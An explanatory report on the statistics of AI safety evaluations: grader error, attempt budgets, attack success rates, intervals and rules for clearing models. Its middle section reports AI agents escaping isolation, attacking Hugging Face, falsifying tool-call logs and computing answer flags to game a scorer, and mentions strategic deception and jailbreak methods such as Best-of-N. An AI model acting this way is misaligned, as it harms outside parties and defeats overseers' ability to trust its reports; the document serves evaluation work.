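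*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) comes close to measuring how well one automated grader can check another. People labelled 6,642 responses that a grader called StrongREJECT had marked as harmful, and found 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless. The paper swaps the percentages printed beside these counts, but the counts fit its remark that responses become fewer as harmfulness rises. They imply that only about 22% of the reported successes were real. Four other automated graders performed on average only slightly better than a coin toss on these responses. The sample was difficult because StrongREJECT had already misclassified every harmless response in it, but a second grader has to handle such cases to be a useful check.

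The paper also describes how false successes accumulate under Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the response that a grader rates most harmful. With that many attempts, the grader will probably misclassify at least one harmless response as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the share of flags that are correct. This can improve the estimated rate, but it can't identify which flagged responses are actually harmful, and showing that a failure can happen requires at least one that is.

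Some newer graders do better. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with one human annotator on 95 of 100 examples and with the other on 96, while the annotators agreed with each other on 97. The grader's task was easier than most because it could compare each response with a summary of the expected unsafe answer. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports that, on 80 examples, two automated graders agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another. These samples are too small to establish an error rate as low as 1%.

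Graders also err in different directions. *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, found that three graders, Grok, Gemini and Fanar, missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses. Fanar's misses outnumbered its false flags by up to 20 to one, while another grader did the opposite. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that graders are better at recognising explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. When automated graders disagree about a response, someone still has to determine which is right.

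### What confirmation must establish

A confirmed case needs more than a correct label. The evaluator has to establish five things.

- **The output is harmful or correct.** In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a response could count as harmful if the model complied, even if its instructions would fail in practice. That makes sense for a safety test, but in a capability test the evaluator must show that the output works, for example by running an exploit on a fresh copy of the target.
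- **The log is genuine.** An agent with enough control over its computer can falsify the record of its actions. In transcripts from a real attack in July 2026, investigators found that about 7% contained falsified tool calls, where the recorded command or result differed from what actually happened.
- **The model solved the task as intended.** Otherwise the success may depend on a fault in the test and reveal little about the skill in question.
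- **The answer was not leaked.** The model may find it online or remember it from training. When OpenAI lets models browse during a test on laboratory protocols, it blocks certain websites, uses a classifier to flag possible cheating and has people review every flagged run.
- **The conditions are stated.** These include the model version, the tools, the safeguards in force, the instructions and the number of attempts.

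Evaluators often put more effort into checking failures than successes. Google DeepMind sampled transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's tests to find spurious failures and bugs, using automated checks for 12 problems such as faulty tool calls and error messages. Those checks guard against underestimating a model. To confirm a success, evaluators must look for faults that may have made the task too easy.

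### Reading the record and repeating the behaviour

An evaluator can confirm a case by examining its record, which can establish that the event happened, or by getting the model to do the same thing again. Repeating the behaviour shows that it was not a one-off and lets the evaluator vary the conditions to look for its cause.

Requiring a repeat works for failures as common as Model B's 8%, but it would discard most rare ones. If a model does something once in 100,000 attempts, another 10,000 attempts have only about a 10% chance of reproducing it. Not seeing it again is the expected result and barely counts against the original record.

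For some capabilities, an evaluator can check a result without asking the model to produce it again. If a model has written an exploit, the evaluator can rerun that exploit to test whether it works, however rarely the model writes one. A decision to deceive someone can't be checked this way, because the evaluator has only the record and whatever the model does next time.

### Gemini 3 Pro's shortcuts and the "Leaked Token" scenario

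A success is harder to interpret when the model used a shortcut. Google DeepMind counted two Gemini 3 Pro solutions that used shortcuts as successes, to err on the side of caution, after its experts read the transcripts and found that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier.

The transcripts show that the model solved nine hard challenges as intended and completed two others by a shortcut. The experts' view that it could have solved those two properly is a prediction, though a well-informed one. Counting them was reasonable for an alert threshold, since a mistake would have led to an unnecessary closer look. A researcher claiming that the model had a particular skill should report nine, which is still more than the six that Gemini 2.5 models solved.

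GPT-5.2-Codex had a similar success in "Leaked Token", one of the simulated networks in OpenAI's Cyber Range. The scenario requires a model to gain extra privileges through insecure services, find credentials and use them to reach another machine. GPT-5.2-Codex was the first model to complete it. It used what OpenAI calls an unintended attack path, which OpenAI scored as a pass. Without that pass, the model would have passed seven of the 11 scenarios instead of eight, the same seven as GPT-5.2-Thinking.

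If the unintended path relied on a weakness that real networks also have, the model demonstrated a genuine attack and perhaps some ingenuity, since real attackers can use any route that works. If the path relied on a flaw in the simulation, the success is weak evidence of what the model could do in a real network. OpenAI's December card doesn't describe the path, so readers can be sure only that the model reached the objective in that simulated network. The pass isn't good evidence that the model had the chain of skills the scenario was meant to test.

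### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must attack a program through a specified flaw. Some of the agents escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two investigators from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

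The central existence claim, that OpenAI's agents attacked a real company's systems, has unusually strong support because the victim, Hugging Face, had its own records. Fortune (2026) describes a technical post-mortem by Hugging Face, which reported cutting off the agents' access on 13 July. METR's analysis of the agents' transcripts supports that date. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked for credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been. OpenAI also had CrowdStrike, a security company, and other advisers check its understanding of what the models had done (OpenAI, 2026).

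The agents' own logs were less reliable. The falsified tool calls mentioned above come from this incident and appear in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The agents were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. All the falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. Most transcripts were also missing a small part of the agent's activity.

The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though agents running that model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and sometimes adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately deceived them. These weaknesses make the account of how the agents reasoned and cooperated less certain, but they give little reason to doubt that the attack happened.

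The incident also shows how a leaked answer could have produced false successes. An agent proves it has completed an ExploitGym task by submitting a piece of data called a flag. The agents worked out how to calculate the flags without attacking the programs. Many didn't use this method because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. METR understands that OpenAI's version didn't check transcripts, so the calculated flags would have counted as successes.

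OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to a highly capable research model that was available only inside the company, and says the models were operating under reduced safeguards. METR estimates that this model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. The investigators could read the record but couldn't run the model to reproduce the behaviour, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to have complete transcripts and the ability to run every model involved in similar situations.

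### Frequency, comparisons and the size of the risk

Even a count of 700 agents doesn't establish a failure rate, because the agents read one another's messages and joined a shared effort. They are closer to one event than to 700 independent ones. METR found that more than 90% of the agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and most never appeared on the board. Many of those that did had tasks that were impossible to complete as specified. Neither the count nor the percentage indicates how often an agent with an ordinary task and normal safeguards would attack a company.

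A single success also isn't enough to rank two models. GPT-5.2-Codex completed "Leaked Token" when the older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not, but it failed two other scenarios that the older model had passed. Models can get different numbers of attempts, too. Google DeepMind counted a cyber challenge as solved after one success, and allowed Gemini 3 Pro 75 attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 200. A challenge that a model solves on 1% of attempts would have a 53% chance of counting as solved with 75 attempts and an 87% chance with 200. Gemini 3 Pro also had tools that the others lacked, and Google DeepMind warns against a strict comparison.

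The size of the risk depends on how often a failure occurs in use, how much harm it does and what might prevent it. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in limited circumstances. Google DeepMind's experts accepted that users might occasionally encounter this, but considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was poor at avoiding detection and at understanding its own situation. It had solved one of four stealth challenges and three of 11 on situational awareness. The attack at Hugging Face caused real harm, but OpenAI and METR had agreed that the investigation would not cover whether it belonged to a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

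## Measuring how often failures happen

Evaluators often report the share of tasks that a model completed at least once. This looks like a success rate, but it depends heavily on how many times the model tried. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so

P(at least one success in n attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The family-wise error rate has the same form, with tests in place of attempts. "Success" means the outcome the evaluator is looking for, which in a safety test is a harmful response.

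| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 75 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 7% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 53% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Google DeepMind scored its cyber challenges this way, with between 10 and 200 attempts at each, depending on the model and the difficulty. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 10% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 200. With 200 attempts, the measure can't distinguish a model that succeeds 5% of the time from one that always succeeds.

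The chance of at least one success is the right quantity to measure when an attacker can discard failed attempts. The evaluator should choose a number of attempts that such an attacker could plausibly make and report that number with the score.

### Scores with different attempt budgets

A model with a 0.38% success rate is about as likely to solve a challenge at least once in 200 attempts as a model with a 1% success rate is in 75. Google DeepMind gave its Gemini 2.0 models only 10 to 30 attempts per challenge and gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 200. If all of these models had a 1% chance of success per attempt at some challenge, Gemini 2.5 Flash would look much more capable than the 2.0 models.

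Gemini 3 Pro solved more hard challenges than the 2.5 Flash and Pro models, even though it had fewer attempts than either. The number of attempts therefore can't explain its lead, but its longer step limits and extra tools could explain part of it.

An evaluator who knows that c of n attempts succeeded can convert the result to a smaller budget of k attempts. The chance that a random selection of k attempts contains at least one success is

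1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k).

If a model succeeds once in 200 attempts, its estimated chance of succeeding at least once in 75 attempts is 37.5%. This conversion only works for fewer attempts than the model was given. To predict results for more attempts, the evaluator has to estimate p, the chance of success on a single attempt, and a challenge with no successes gives very little information about p.

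Attempt budgets can differ even within one document. In its GPT-5.2-Codex system card, OpenAI scored the three cyber tests in three ways. For capture-the-flag problems, it ran 16 attempts and reported the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts. For CVE-Bench, it made three attempts per challenge and reported the average success rate of single attempts. It counted a Cyber Range scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 trials. A model that succeeded on 20% of attempts at every task would score about 93% on the capture-the-flag problems, 20% on CVE-Bench and 97% on Cyber Range.

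OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives two measures of the same results. Irregular, an outside security company, found that GPT-5.4 Thinking solved five of 11 long cyber scenarios, or 45%, but succeeded on only 11% of attempts on average. The 45% is the share of scenarios the model can solve, and the 11% indicates how reliable it is.

### When attack success rates are comparable

The attack success rate is the share of forbidden requests that someone gets a model to fulfill. Researchers use it to rank models by safety and to test whether a new safeguard works. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of these comparisons are unsound because the rates measure different things.

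One example from Chouldechova and colleagues is a published comparison of two methods for getting past a model's restrictions. The new method scored 89% and the established one 31%. For the new method, the researchers generated 392 responses to each request and used an automated scorer to select one, but they generated only one response per request for the established method. If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful response on each try, the chance of getting at least one harmful response in 392 tries is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to judging a new drug by two-year survival and the old drug by three-year survival.

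They also tested how repetition affects the rate. They collected 49 responses to each of 100 requests from Meta's older Llama 2 models at each of many randomness settings. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20%, except at the most random settings. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose as the output became more random.

The share of requests that succeed at least once over repeated attempts depends on how success is spread across the requests, as well as on the average success rate. Suppose 20% of requests always succeed and the rest never do. The share is then 20%, however often the evaluator repeats them. If every request instead succeeds 20% of the time, 49 attempts will produce at least one success on practically every request. Both cases average 20%, so an evaluator can't calculate this share after 49 attempts from the average alone.

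In a further test, Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 the same 160 requests 50 times each, without any special method, and succeeded at least once on 83% of them. The best of 17 specialised methods in an earlier study had scored 88%, also with about 50 attempts, and many of the others scored below 60% on Llama models. The two studies used different graders, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but repetition could account for most of the apparent effectiveness of such methods.

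A fair comparison needs an equal number of attempts and prompts that represent the harm in question. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities and found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, was borderline in seven and was clearly acceptable in two. A high success rate on that set is therefore poor evidence of danger. A grader that makes different errors on different models can also create a gap between their scores when the models behave the same. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that only aims to find examples of bad behaviour from these requirements, since showing that a behaviour exists doesn't require a comparable rate.

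### Reversals in OpenAI's Cyber Range

Even with equal budgets, a score based on one success can vary a lot from run to run. In OpenAI's December 2025 results, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed two Cyber Range scenarios, Financial Capital and HTTPS Oracle, that GPT-5.2-Codex failed, so the newer model appeared to have lost two abilities.

Suppose both models actually succeed in 5% of trials. Each then passes a scenario with probability

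1 − 0.95^16 = 0.56

and fails it with probability 0.44. The chance that the older model passes and the newer one fails is 0.56 × 0.44, or about 25%. The opposite result is equally likely, so two identical models would disagree on such a scenario about half the time.

On four of the 11 scenarios, at least one of the two models failed. If both models had a 5% success rate on all four, the newer model would appear to lose to the older one on two or more of them in about 26% of runs. Apparent losses are most likely at a success rate near 5%, but the chance of one on a given scenario stays above 10% for any rate between about 0.7% and 13%.

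This doesn't prove that chance caused the two reversals. The older model might have succeeded in all 16 trials, and then the newer model's failure would be strong evidence of a real decline. OpenAI's table gives only a pass or fail for each scenario, so readers can't tell how many trials succeeded. If the newer model had no successes in 16 trials, the older model would need at least five in 16 for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

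Later results contain more reversals. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 11, and calls this a step down. The models' results differ on only one scenario, Firewall Evasion, so chance could easily explain the gap. But GPT-5.4 Thinking also scored lower on CVE-Bench, so a small real difference is possible.

The reversal on Leaked Token may have a different explanation. GPT-5.2-Codex passed it through an unintended route, and both later models failed it. If that route was no longer available to them, they faced a harder task, and more trials wouldn't make the results comparable.

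### Three completions against six

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on a simulated 32-step network attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts, and a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the model completed it in six of ten. One completion is enough to prove that the model can finish the attack, but the increase from three to six is much weaker evidence that the later checkpoint is better.

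Fisher's exact test calculates how likely a difference at least this large would be if both versions had the same success rate. It holds the totals fixed at nine successes and 11 failures and considers every way of dividing them between two groups of ten. The probability that the earlier version gets three or fewer of the nine successes is 0.185. Including equally extreme results in the other direction doubles this to p = 0.37, so equally capable versions would show a gap at least this large in more than a third of such comparisons.

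The later checkpoint would have needed nine successes in its ten attempts for a significant result. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, ten attempts per checkpoint would produce a significant difference only about 12% of the time. Detecting the improvement 80% of the time would require 40 to 50 attempts per checkpoint. The nonsignificant result therefore doesn't show that the checkpoints are equal, and an evaluator might reasonably believe in the improvement if other tests supported it.

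*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which presents a statistics package called evalstats, recommends intervals for differences over significance tests. Here, a standard method gives a 95% interval from −12 to +60 percentage points, which shows that the data are consistent with both no change and a very large improvement. The package does not calculate any statistics for fewer than 15 items.

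Comparing low failure rates takes many more attempts. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With two widely used public test sets, which have 520 and 400 prompts, the chances of detecting it are only 23% and 19%.

### Counting prompts or responses

When a model answers each prompt several times, the evaluator can calculate the share of prompts with at least one failure or the share of all responses that are failures. The share of responses is usually closer to what users experience, because they receive single responses. The share of prompts tends to rise with the number of responses per prompt, as follows from the n-attempt formula.

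Kaur found a case in which readers can't calculate the failure rate per response. Anthropic reported in its model card for Claude 2, an early version of its chatbot, that four of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but didn't report how many of those were bad. If one bad response was enough to count a prompt, between four and 20 responses were bad, a rate of 0.2% to 1.2%.

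Multiple responses to one prompt also provide less information than the same number of responses to different prompts. With m responses per prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

is the factor by which correlation increases the variance of the measured rate. For five responses with a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so 1,640 responses would be about as informative as 547 independent ones. The same formula applies to groups of similar prompts. Even a correlation of 0.1 within groups of 25 reduces the effective sample to 29% of its nominal size.

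Kaur recommends that developers publish the numbers of failures and trials in the same unit, along with the correlation or the effective sample size. In a preliminary review of nine public documents on advanced models, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact counts of both failures and trials, and none with enough information about correlation.

### Intervals for many rates at once

In a suite with 20 categories, the evaluator estimates 20 failure rates. An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true rate about 95% of the time. If the categories are independent, all 20 intervals contain their true rates in about 36% of runs.

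Simultaneous 95% intervals for 20 categories are wide enough that all 20 contain the true failure rates in about 95% of runs. The simplest method divides the 5% error rate by 20, as when correcting significance levels, which gives each category a 99.75% interval. For five failures in 100 prompts, the ordinary Wilson interval runs from 2.2% to 11.2%, and the simultaneous one from 1.4% to 16.1%. Narrowing the simultaneous interval to the width of the ordinary one takes about 2.4 times as many prompts.

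Readers need the wider, simultaneous intervals when they look through all 20 results and pick out the worst. In 65% of runs, Model A's worst category has five or more failures, and its ordinary interval lies entirely above the true rate of 2%, so a reader would wrongly conclude that the model was weak there. With simultaneous intervals, this mistake happens in about 8% of runs, slightly more than intended because the Wilson formula is approximate. An ordinary interval is adequate for a category the evaluator chose before seeing any results.

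### Pulling noisy estimates towards a common mean

Simultaneous intervals show how noisy the estimates are, but partial pooling changes the estimates themselves. It assumes that the categories have broadly similar failure rates, so an unusually high count in one category is probably partly due to chance. It therefore moves that category's estimate towards the common mean.

Let k be the number of failures in n prompts and q the common failure rate. The prior weight w is the number of prompts that the common rate counts for. The pooled estimate is

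(k + wq)/(n + w).

Suppose a category has five failures in 100 prompts, the common rate is 2% and the prior weight is 200. The common rate then counts as four failures in 200 prompts, so the estimate is (5 + 4)/(100 + 200), or 3%. The category's own 5% rate has one third of the weight in this estimate.

For a category whose true rate is 2%, pooling reduces the typical error from 1.4 percentage points to about 0.5. But it distorts the estimates for outliers. Model B's bad category has a true failure rate of 8%, and its pooled estimate averages 4%. The estimate doesn't reach 5% until the category has 11 failures, so comparing it with the 5% level is equivalent to raising the threshold from five failures to 11. The bad category would then count against the model in only about 18% of runs.

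Hierarchical models estimate the common rate and the prior weight from the data. If the categories differ greatly, the weight is low and each category's estimate stays close to its own observed rate. This has limited benefit when there is a single outlier among 20 categories. The true mean and spread of Model B's categories imply a prior weight of about 130 prompts, and eight failures would then give an estimate of 4.8%, still just below the level.

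The problem is the assumed distribution of true rates. Under the usual model (a beta distribution), with a common rate of 2% and a weight of 200, a category has only about a one in 16,000 chance of having a true rate of 8% or more, so most of a high count is treated as bad luck. A heavier-tailed model allows for occasional outliers. For example, the evaluator could assume that each category has a 95% chance of following the original distribution and a 5% chance of having a true rate anywhere between 0% and 20%.

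| Failures in 100 prompts | Usual pooled estimate | Heavier-tailed estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| 8 | 4.0% | 5.7% |
| 12 | 5.3% | 12.2% |

The heavier-tailed model treats small excesses as noise and leaves large ones mostly unchanged. Its estimate reaches 5% at eight failures instead of 11, which raises the chance of catching Model B's bad category from 18% to 55%. But the result depends on the 5% share and the 20% ceiling, and 20 categories provide little evidence for choosing either. An evaluator who uses pooling in a safety decision should publish the unpooled rates too.

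Government bodies have begun to recommend models of this kind. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents AISI's hierarchical framework for evaluations that are expensive to run, have random results and group tasks at several levels. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, uses generalised linear mixed models. In a simple version, the log-odds of success on a prompt are the sum of an overall level, an effect for the category and an effect for the prompt's difficulty.

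Such models also estimate how much of the variation comes from differences between prompts and how much from repeated attempts at the same prompt, so the evaluator can decide whether to add prompts or attempts. How these models treat an outlier depends on the distribution the evaluator assumes for the category effects, and adding prompts or attempts doesn't change that.

### From test rates to rare failures in use

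Tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while a popular model may answer billions. A failure that occurs once in a million responses has a 0.1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 prompts, but would occur about 1,000 times in a billion responses. The test will probably record no failures, so scaling up its measured rate would wrongly predict none.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the prompt produces the harmful behaviour on a single attempt. This gives more information about each prompt, because two prompts that both receive safe responses may have probabilities of one in 100 and one in a billion. The evaluator can estimate the probability by sampling many responses or, with less computation, by calculating how likely the model is to produce one particular harmful text.

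If a model receives n prompts with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

This is the n-attempt formula with a different probability for each attempt. A few prompts with high probabilities often account for most of the risk, so the method focuses on them. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert each prompt's elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and assume that among the riskiest prompts, the score for Q(n) rises linearly with log n. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

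Under this assumption, −log Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n increases tenfold. Suppose the riskiest 1% of test prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.1%, and the riskiest 0.1% have probabilities of at least 1%. Then −log Q(n) is 6.91 at n = 100 and 4.61 at n = 1,000, so the factor is two thirds. Two more tenfold increases bring it to 2.05 at n = 100,000, so the forecast for the riskiest prompt in 100,000 is a 13% chance of failure per attempt.

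Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for specific harmful information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, the share rose to 86%.

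The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same set of forecasts in which 72% were within a factor of ten, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average absolute errors were below 0.02 because most of the probabilities were tiny. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumes a log-normal distribution.

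In a smaller experiment with a more realistic measure, Jones and colleagues sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key term that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

The forecasts depend on several assumptions. The test must be large enough for its ten riskiest prompts to show the shape of the tail. Even then, a different set of prompts may give a different line. The largest extrapolation in the experiments was about three orders of magnitude, whereas going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would take six. The prompts the model receives in use must also come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Attackers who adapt their requests to the model's answers violate this assumption, and ordinary users who find new uses for the model may violate it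 too.

Kaur compared two public safety test sets with 9,089 real user queries. On a common measure of text similarity, test prompts scored 0.18 with one another but only 0.057 with the real queries. Prompts written to provoke harmful answers might still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this. Without evidence linking test prompts to real ones, we can't reliably infer the failure rate on one from the rate on the other.

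Developers with many users can sample prompts from actual use. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took conversations between users and an earlier model, removed identifying details, had the new model write the final reply and graded the results automatically. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with its harassment policy, so about 1 in 2,100 would violate it. GPT-5.2-Codex failed 17.8% of the time on a harassment test that OpenAI had deliberately made difficult. The models differ, but the choice of conversations probably explains most of the gap.

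The OpenAI estimate covers the model alone, so the rate should be lower once other safeguards are in place. The estimate is also subject to error because usage changes over time and OpenAI can't fully reconstruct each conversation's original context. OpenAI uses these estimates mainly to check for large increases in failures. Comparisons between models are less vulnerable to these errors than the rates themselves, provided the errors affect both models in the same way.

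## Showing that every risk is below its level

The any-category rule starts from the hypothesis that a model is acceptable and flags it only if the results contradict this. To clear a model, an evaluator has to start from the opposite hypothesis, that at least one true failure rate has reached its level, and clear the model only if the results contradict that.

Failing to find a danger does not show that the risk is below its level. Suppose a category records four failures in 100 prompts, which doesn't count against the model under the any-category rule. If the category's true failure rate were exactly 5%, which is unacceptable, it would still record four or fewer failures in 44% of runs. Four failures are therefore weak evidence that the true rate is below 5%.

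For stronger evidence, the evaluator calculates how often a category with a true rate of exactly 5% would have as few failures as were observed, or fewer, and passes the category only if the answer is 5% of runs or less. The first 5% is the level. The second is a separate error limit, the greatest chance the evaluator accepts of passing a category that has reached the level. With 100 prompts, a category at the level has at most one failure in 3.7% of runs and at most two in 11.8%, so a category passes only if it has no more than one failure.

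Drug regulators reverse the burden of proof in this way for generic medicines. The manufacturer has to show that its drug is practically equivalent to the brand-name drug, whereas most trials aim to show a difference (Berger and Hsu, 1996, *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets*). OpenAI did something similar when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule that level out. Duvenaud (2024), in *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, describes work at Anthropic on arguing that a model won't be dangerous under a wide variety of conditions, and calls this "a really hard claim to support".

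### What zero failures can show

The upper bound on a model's true failure rate p is the value at which (1 − p)^n, the chance of no failures in n independent attempts, falls to the error limit:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so for large n the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. For 100 prompts without a failure, the exact bound is 2.95%. If the true rate were higher than that, a run without failures would happen less than 5% of the time. This is different from saying that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 2.95%.

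The same formula gives the number of prompts that an evaluator needs for a particular claim, if the model never fails:

| Claim about the true failure rate | Prompts needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 |
| Below 0.001% | 299,572 |

Kaur gives all but the first of these figures and uses 100,000 independent prompts as an example of a practical maximum. With that many prompts, no test of this kind could support the last claim. Public test sets are much smaller. If a model has no failures on a set of 520 prompts, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would have no failures on that set 59% of the time, so the result can't show that the rate is below 0.1%.

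A run without failures is strong evidence of a low failure rate when failures would otherwise be common. Kaur compares two possible failure rates, one half the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean run of 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely. Kaur concludes that, at the higher pair of rates, a clean run is stronger evidence than a single failure. However, a single failure in 520 prompts also favours the lower rate in that pair, since a model that fails 1% of the time would be expected to fail about five times.

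### Gemini 3 Pro's 13 simulated attacks

Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 harder cyber challenges that Google DeepMind gave it after the alert. The upper bound on the share of such challenges it could complete is

1 − 0.05^(1/13) = 0.21.

A model that could complete one in five challenges would still fail all 13 about 5.5% of the time. Google DeepMind would have needed 59 challenges without a success to bring the upper bound on the model's success rate below 5%.

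Even the 21% figure holds only if the 13 challenges are a random sample of the attacks that matter. Google DeepMind wrote the challenges, and there is no list of all realistic attacks to sample from. The critical level also doesn't correspond to a particular share of challenges, so the evaluator would still have to argue that a model able to complete up to 21% of them is below that level.

More attempts at the same challenges can't replace new challenges. If a model failed all 20 attempts at each of 13 challenges, the formula with n = 260 would give a valid upper bound of 1.1% on its average success rate for those challenges. But the model might often succeed on a fourteenth, and the sample size for estimating how it does on new challenges is still 13.

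### Clearing a model only when every category passes

For a whole suite, the evaluator needs to limit the chance of clearing a model whose risk is unacceptable in at least one category. Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, solved this problem for manufactured goods. His example is upholstery fabric, which had to meet nine standards for properties such as strength, shrinkage, colourfastness and flammability. His rule tests each property separately at the full error limit and accepts the fabric only if it passes every test. Statisticians now call this an intersection-union test.

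Applied to an AI model, the rule wrongly clears an unacceptable model at most 5% of the time, without any correction for the number of categories. The proof is short. If the model is unacceptable, at least one category, say category i, has a true failure rate at or above its level. The evaluator clears the model only if all categories pass, which can't happen unless category i passes. Therefore

P(all categories pass) ≤ P(category i passes) ≤ 5%.

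The proof holds for any number of categories and doesn't assume that they are independent. Berger points out that some of the fabric measurements are counts and others are continuous, and that some are probably correlated, so a realistic joint model of all nine would be very difficult to write. The rule doesn't need such a model. One would be similarly difficult to write for an AI test suite that combines pass rates, expert scores and task completions.

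The proof requires each test to stay within its own error limit. If a grader misses a third of the failures, a category with a true failure rate of 5% has a measured rate of about 3.3% and passes more often than the evaluator intended.

The chance of wrongly clearing a model is highest when one category is exactly at its level and the others almost never fail. With 100 prompts, that chance is 3.7%. If two independent categories are exactly at their levels, it falls to 0.14%.

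Berger and Hsu apply the same reasoning to generic drugs. A regulator wants to know that the body doesn't absorb much less or much more of the generic than of the original. The manufacturer has to rule out each possibility with a separate test, and both tests can use the full 5%.

### The cost of clearing an acceptable model

Guarding against missed dangers causes false alarms, if failing to clear an acceptable model counts as one. Model A, whose true failure rate is 2%, records at most one failure in a category of 100 prompts 40% of the time. The chance that it does so in all 20 categories is 0.40^20, or about one in 77 million. The same model passed the any-category rule in 35% of runs.

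More prompts reduce this cost. In the table, every row keeps the chance of wrongly clearing an unacceptable model at or below 5%.

| Prompts per category | Most failures allowed | One of Model A's categories passes | Evaluator clears Model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 40% | under 0.001% |
| 200 | 4 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 400 | 12 | 94% | 28% |
| 500 | 16 | 97% | 59% |
| 554 | 19 | 99% | 83% |
| 700 | 25 | 99.8% | 95% |

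Clearing Model A at least 80% of the time therefore requires about 550 prompts per category, or 11,000 in total, compared with 2,000 in the original suite. With 400 prompts per category, the any-category rule cleared Model A more than 99% of the time because it allowed up to 19 failures in each category. But a category with a true failure rate of exactly 5% would then pass 47% of the time.

Clearing an acceptable model takes many more prompts when its true rates are close to the level than when they are far below it. If the true rate is 0.5% in every category, 200 prompts per category are enough to clear the model 93% of the time. If the rate is 4%, the evaluator needs roughly 6,500 prompts per category for an 80% chance of clearing it.

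A better way of combining the 20 results is unlikely to save much. Berger shows that, under somewhat stricter conditions, his rule is the least likely to reject acceptable goods among rules that have the same error limit and never penalize a better result.

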